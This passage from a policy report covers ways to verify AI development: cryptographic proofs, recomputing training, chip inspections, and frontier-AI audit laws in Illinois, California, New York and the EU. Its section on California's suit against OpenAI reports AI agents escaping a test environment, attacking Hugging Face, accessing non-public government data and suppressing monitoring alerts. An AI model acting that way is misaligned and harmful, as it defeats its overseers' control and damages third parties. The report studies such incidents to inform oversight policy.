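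Another limitation is that FlashProve's proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, rather than the version companies normally run. It uses whole numbers because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds slightly differently from one machine to another. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 ordinary replies the researchers checked matched the whole-number version's preferred tokens at every position. A developer would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version or accept a looser check that gives less assurance.

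*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system that proves whole replies from models with about 32 billion parameters. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proofs are mathematically sound but not zero-knowledge, and an observer could learn a closed model's weights after about 20,000 of them. For now, Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

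In theory, FlashProve hides the model's weights. Its creators verified the protocol's security using Lean, software that checks mathematical arguments, but they do not guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the working code match. No formal check covers the program that generates the proofs. A mistake in that program should not let a false proof pass a sound checker, but it could leak what the proof was supposed to hide. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

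Proofs of how a developer trained a large model are less advanced. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published in June, describes them as prototypes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has since reported proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but each proof covers a challenge of only 512 tokens. A training run on a trillion tokens contains about two billion pieces of that length, so for now a verifier could check only a tiny sample of them.

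### Recomputing a sample of the training

Repeating parts of a training run is a cheaper way to check it. Developers already save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer also fix the order of the data and the random starting values, so that it cannot easily invent a different history later. The developer would then give the verifier a transcript containing the data, the training software and the checkpoints.

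The verifier picks a segment of the training run, retrains from the checkpoint at its start using the data the developer listed, and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint at its end. The two will not match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. The verifier therefore divides the distance between them by the average distance that the original and repeated training moved the weights. If each moved the weights by 10 units and the results are 0.3 units apart, the error is 3%. A verifier who tolerates 5% would accept the segment.

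A verifier could, for example, check a developer's claim that it trained a model on a declared dataset containing no instructions for cyberattacks. Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only a sample of the segments recorded in the developer's transcript. As with sampling whole training runs, this is much more likely to catch a transcript with many false segments than one with a single false segment.

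Choi and her colleagues also found a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, but the effect fades. The verifier measures how much better the model predicts the listed text than similar text it has never seen. If this advantage doesn't jump at the checkpoint where the developer says it used the text, the transcript is suspect. The size of the jump also helps the verifier estimate how much of the listed data the developer might have skipped.

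These checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing cost of training. On a $100 million run, that would be $1.3 million, about the price of an AAL-2 audit. But the largest model tested had 1 billion parameters. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved the checks secure against every kind of false transcript, and they expect a verifier to miss a change that affects only a few pieces of data.

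The bigger problem is that the verifier sees the data and the weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that encryption alone does not solve this, because the verifier has to decrypt the weights to repeat the training. The verifier could instead work inside the developer's building under managed access, or use a sealed machine once such machines can handle large training jobs. Until then, training records suit a developer and a verifier who already trust each other with secrets.

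### Choosing a method

The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because each team measured its overhead against a different baseline.

| Work | What it checks | Largest model | Measured overhead | What the sceptic must still trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | A test result | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the cost of a GPU | The hardware maker | Prototype; suitable GPUs exist |
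| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training and facts about the data | Small image and film models | Up to 328 seconds per image per step | Cryptography; that nobody manipulated the data | Prototype |
| Help Net Security on FlashProve | Which model gave a reply | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion in use | 72–94 times normal GPU time | Cryptography; that the code matches the verified protocol | Research prototype |
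| Solberg | Which model gave a reply | About 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times normal running time | Cryptography; that the code is right | Prototype for public weights |
| Choi and colleagues | Which data trained a model | 1 billion parameters | As little as 1.3% of training | The verifier, with the data and weights | Experiments on small models |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties trust only cryptography. For continuous checks, it recommends proving only a sample or using secure hardware. A regulator could follow this advice by running its main safety tests on secure hardware and then requesting zero-knowledge proofs for a few randomly chosen replies to customers.

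None of the methods helps much if the test is poor. A proof can show that the developer ran the test and reported the score honestly, but not that the test would catch a dangerous model. For example, a sealed machine will sign the score whether the test has a small or large token budget.

The methods can also give a false impression of certainty, because "cryptographically proven" sounds stronger than "passed a short test of moderate difficulty". Each published result should state which test was used, who chose it and how often it misses known problems. A sealed machine makes it easier to use good questions, because the auditor can keep them secret so that the developer cannot train its model on the answers.

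### Runs that nobody declared

A developer could prove every detail of one training run and still conduct another in secret. To find undeclared runs, verifiers have to start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking them from the factory, because few companies make them and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to confirm that none leave. The operator would then account for how it used them.

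For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If verifiers confirm that 80 million went to permitted work, 7.6 million remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs 20 million chip-hours could not have happened there. But ten such sites would have 76 million unexplained chip-hours between them, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. The verifiers therefore have to add up the unexplained hours across all sites, and may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

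Confirming that the work is permitted could also expose secrets. Verifiers could rerun a sample of it, much as Choi and her colleagues propose for training, but the work may include customers' data or a company's best ideas. Measuring electricity use would reveal less, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably distinguish between kinds of work if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors.

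### What two governments could start now

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They had the United States and China in mind, and judged that most of the methods they surveyed would need years of research. Their estimates, from November 2024, fall roughly into four groups:

- Governments could begin physical inspections at once if they agreed on access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers also have strong precedents.
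- With minor changes to existing technology, operators could limit how fast data moves in and out of small groups of chips. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.
- Engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant processor, to sit beside existing chips and check what they are doing, in less than two years.
- More research is needed on chips that securely report their own location, and on data centres that both countries trust to rerun each other's work.

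Two years later, researchers were still working on many of these problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, lists talks on secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and physical sensors.

Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology, but they assume that governments are strongly willing to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman give a reason to doubt that assumption, since rival governments have refused such access. An inspector who counts chips learns where a country keeps its computing power and how much it has, which could be useful in a conflict. Still, counting chips exposes much less than reading software or examining weights, so rivals would probably find it the easiest kind of inspection to accept.

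Rivals could also give access to a third party that reports only whether each side complied. This avoids the trade-off in principle, but both sides have to believe that the third party is impartial and free of spies, and Iraq had good reason to suspect that its inspectors included spies. A sealed machine avoids human inspectors, but Chinese and American officials might not trust signatures from each other's chips. Zero-knowledge proofs are fairer to both sides because each government can write its own software to check them. The governments would still need inspectors to count the chips, since a proof covers only declared work.

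## What do the laws require, and can they be enforced?

A government can require companies within its borders to accept checks that a rival government would refuse. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws on frontier AI developers. Only Illinois's law required yearly outside audits, and the first was still more than a year away.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois act is substantially modelled on the other two. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify officials of serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that SB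 53, the RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

| Regime | Who is covered | Outside audit | Who picks the auditor | Guaranteed access | What is published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Not required | – | None | Safety framework; reports on new models | $1 million per violation |
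| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Not required | – | None | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Developer | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Adds a summary of the audit and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Not required by the Act; Code signatories promise outside evaluations, with exceptions | Developer under the Code; the Commission for its own tests | The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
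| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Promised | Company | None in law | No legal duty | None |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest of these regimes. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

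Outsiders may also struggle to learn how such voluntary arrangements work. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents on a separate voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with the non-profit that sued for them.

### The audit in Illinois

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require an independent audit of their compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year from 2028. A company that crosses the size threshold later has 90 days to comply.

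The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks. These rules require the company to follow its own framework, which has to cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the danger that a model in internal use will evade oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the company must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

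This review checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The company can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 would have been lawful under these terms.

An auditor can demand all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. But the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not mention interviews or the use of a working model, and a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents. An auditor who could not question staff or take notes would find it hard to compare hundreds of records with what people did.

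Protection for employees has a similar gap. The act bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, the emergency management agency, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors. An employee who told the auditor about a skipped test would therefore have less certain protection than one who told the attorney general, and the dismissals at OpenAI suggest that staff will notice the difference.

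The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the results. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. The act does not provide for backchecks like those in Gujarat. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that promotes a developer's products could audit that developer.

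Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and information they used. Readers will therefore learn much more about how the auditor worked than HireVue's customers did.

The company may redact the report itself, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor has no stated right to dispute a redaction in public, unlike METR under its agreement with Anthropic. The attorney general and the agency also receive only the redacted report, even on request. They might obtain the full text in an investigation, but the audit section does not entitle them to it.

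A developer can be fined for skipping the audit, making a materially false statement about its compliance or breaking its own framework. The maximum fine of $3 million is small for these companies, at 0.015% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. A first fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million, which could be less than the price of an AAL-2 audit. A skipped audit would be easy to notice, though, because the company's website would have no report. The act does not require a company to delay a release while it fixes a serious problem found by the auditor.

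The act also requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but auditors have hardly begun to agree on any for frontier AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a panel at which Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure. His point is reasonable, and the 18 months between the signing and the first audits leave some time for this work.

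OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, is meant to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. Developers know which criteria are practical, but they should not be the only ones to write the standard that auditors will apply to them.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

The EU relies more on a public authority. Under the AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

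The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's ordinary technical interface or by other means, including the source code, and refusing access can lead to a fine. After the evaluation, it can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

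The developer therefore has no say in who examines the model, and it cannot end the evaluator's contract over a bad result. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is also far higher than in Illinois. For a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, it would be $600 million. Even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $6 million, twice the highest penalty in Illinois.

However, the Act does not oblige the Commission to test any particular model, so the Commission may never use its powers. New York City's regulator seldom used its power over hiring software. Illinois requires an audit every year, but the company selects the auditor, who is a weaker examiner than the Commission. The Commission also needs staff with scarce skills, and its powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. A dangerous model that a company uses only inside its American offices is harder for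 the Commission to reach, whereas the Illinois law explicitly covers internal use.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary text that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, partly fills the gap between documents and official tests. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Because there are so few evaluators, the second exception could excuse many missing evaluations. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and demonstrate compliance in another way.

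### How earlier bills lost their audits

California considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required them yearly from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was objecting mainly to the bill's threshold, so removing the audits would not have resolved his objection.

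Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder. A version from summer 2025 would have required audits starting in 2030, but the final law doesn't require them. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how much outsiders took part in assessing each new model. A company could apparently meet the second requirement by reporting that no outsiders took part.

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act originally required a yearly audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. They kept fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law close to California's. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states. A common standard saves companies from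 preparing different paperwork for each state, but under this one neither state required an audit.

Illinois may now have reversed that effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have effectively created a national compliance standard, because developers operate their models nationwide. The audit report that Illinois requires will be posted on a public website, where customers and officials in other states can read it.

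California took another route and tried to make audits attractive. The history of SB 813 shows how far the reward shrank:

- In March 2025 the bill offered civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).
- By May it offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes this version.
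- By January 2026 it would have created a state commission on AI standards. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the campaign group Fathom as the bill's source.
- The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote it, lists requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, but neither immunity nor a presumption of care.

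The first version would have been dangerous because a company that sought out a lenient certifier could have gained legal protection as well as good publicity, and injured people would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes. The final version avoids this danger but gives companies less reason to volunteer, though an assessment may still help them in court.

A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The 2025 version of the bill would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct. State officials estimated that running the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). According to a California State Assembly analysis, this version covered only audits required by state statute. It would therefore have excluded voluntary assessments by SB 813's organisations.

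California has therefore begun to organise a supply of auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois does require this, though it does not organise a supply. The two laws could work together if developers covered by the Illinois law chose auditors that met California's standards, but neither law requires them to.

### Who is exempt

The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws spares small firms most of the burden. In Illinois, a start-up with revenue of $40 million that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a framework or an audit. A company that trains only smaller models has none of these duties.

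An AAL-1 audit could cost the start-up as much as 1.5% of its revenue, but it would cost a company at the threshold no more than 0.12%. Illinois also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large corporation cannot stay below the threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. The state charges its administrative costs only to large developers.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale would be exempt from the audit, whatever it had built. The computing threshold is also an imperfect measure, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. The EU sets its computing threshold ten times lower and has no revenue floor, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU's approach covers more of the dangerous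 cases but leaves companies less certain whether the rules apply to them.

Legislators could keep the exemption for small firms but add a narrow exception. A company below $500 million would need an audit only if its own tests or a government institute's showed that a model had crossed a serious danger threshold.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

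The state brought neither of its two claims directly under SB 53. The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says the company gave assurances of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped a test environment.

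The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the argument that unsafe testing exposed businesses, public bodies and internet users to potential harm that outweighed the testing's social value. The complaint alleges, for example, that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

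Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They might include both an agent that briefly ignored an instruction and one that broke into another company.

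OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. The court still has to decide whether the company's safeguards were unlawfully poor and whether its public statements were misleading. It may also have to consider Bonta's allegation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

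OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar accidents. Those accidents may affect whether it is fair to single out OpenAI, but they do not show that its safeguards were adequate.

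California's lawsuit names two defendants, OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it. The state wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, and to make the defendants return money gained through unfair competition and give up profits from any misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

The size of the fines depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted the 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, less than the cheapest audit. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, the total would be $2.5 billion. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing might matter more than a $200,000 fine.

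### Enforcement after harm and audits before it

The suit has already produced evidence that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on the company in October, and the figure of 80 incidents comes from what the company told that office. A prosecutor can demand records under threat of a legal penalty, but an invited evaluator who is refused them can only report the refusal. Other states are using the same leverage, and a coalition of 15 has demanded answers about the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office.

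General consumer law can also cover incidents that the AI laws may not. Illinois recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. SB 53 has much the same list. A regulator would want to hear about a near miss like the Hugging Face attack, but because the attack injured nobody, it would have been reportable only if it met the fourth description, which is open to dispute.

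But California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. A prosecutor also has to know about an incident before suing. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Under the theory of misleading statements, a company that promised careful testing and fell short can be held liable, but one that promised nothing cannot, so lawyers may advise developers to make vaguer safety claims. The suit could also discourage developers from recording incidents, unless Bonta treats OpenAI's own reports as a reason for leniency.

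A yearly audit might not have prevented the attack either. A document review could easily have missed a weakness in the test environment, especially if OpenAI's framework had set no requirements for one. To prevent the attack, auditors would have had to examine the test system itself, and OpenAI would have had to fix the weakness before July.

Audits and lawsuits are therefore more useful together. An audit can reveal a problem before it harms anyone, and the threat of a suit gives the company a reason to fix it. If the company ignores the auditor's warning and an accident follows, the audit report is strong evidence that the accident was foreseeable. Because a report can be used against them in this way, companies also have a reason to seek lenient auditors, which makes Illinois's decision to let developers choose their own more regrettable.

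### An industry body like the one for brokers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

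The comparison is attractive partly because FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, so it can hire specialists without a new government department. It also writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. An AI body could similarly run a common fund for evaluators, like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose.

FINRA's authority comes from the law, however. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and can overrule it. A voluntary AI body would have no such supervisor, and a member that disliked a finding could leave. FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body would have a handful of very large ones. Without a public supervisor, they might agree on tests that they can all pass but that small competitors cannot afford.

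Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders when a company fails, and a requirement that the company fix the faults. FINRA can impose such a requirement on its members, and Congress would probably have to give an AI body the same power.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and the motive to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate what they find and to learn what they can about a competitor's model. This would therefore work best with an independent referee and black-box access.

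### Congress and the states

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI and had overridden none of the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states with a loss of broadband funds.

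The Federal Trade Commission went further in July 2026, when it sought comment on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group that opposes them, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law. The administration can still exert pressure before a bill becomes law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill died in the Utah senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, although its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican.

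Congress has come closer to requiring audits than these disputes suggest. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws about AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Many state lawmakers thought this trade favoured industry too much, and 203 of them signed a letter against the freeze. Fiefia later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

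Two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and would require them to place outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI supports it. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could have blocked much of what Illinois requires.

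The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Under her outline, federal law would override only less protective state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

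Schruers, whose trade group represents technology companies, wants a single national standard and argues that differing state rules burden small businesses most. That is a reasonable concern about AI laws in general, but it hardly applies to the Illinois audit requirement, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

Under a federal minimum, it could also be hard to decide whether the federal law or a state's was "more protective". For example, if the federal law required evaluators inside each company all year but let the company keep their reports confidential, while Illinois required a yearly audit with a public report, the federal check would be better at catching problems but the public would learn more from the Illinois audit. Illinois has partly prepared for this by letting a developer comply with its act by following a federal law instead, but only if that law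 includes audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's own.

Trump could also veto any bill the new Congress passes. When Keith's panel met on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.
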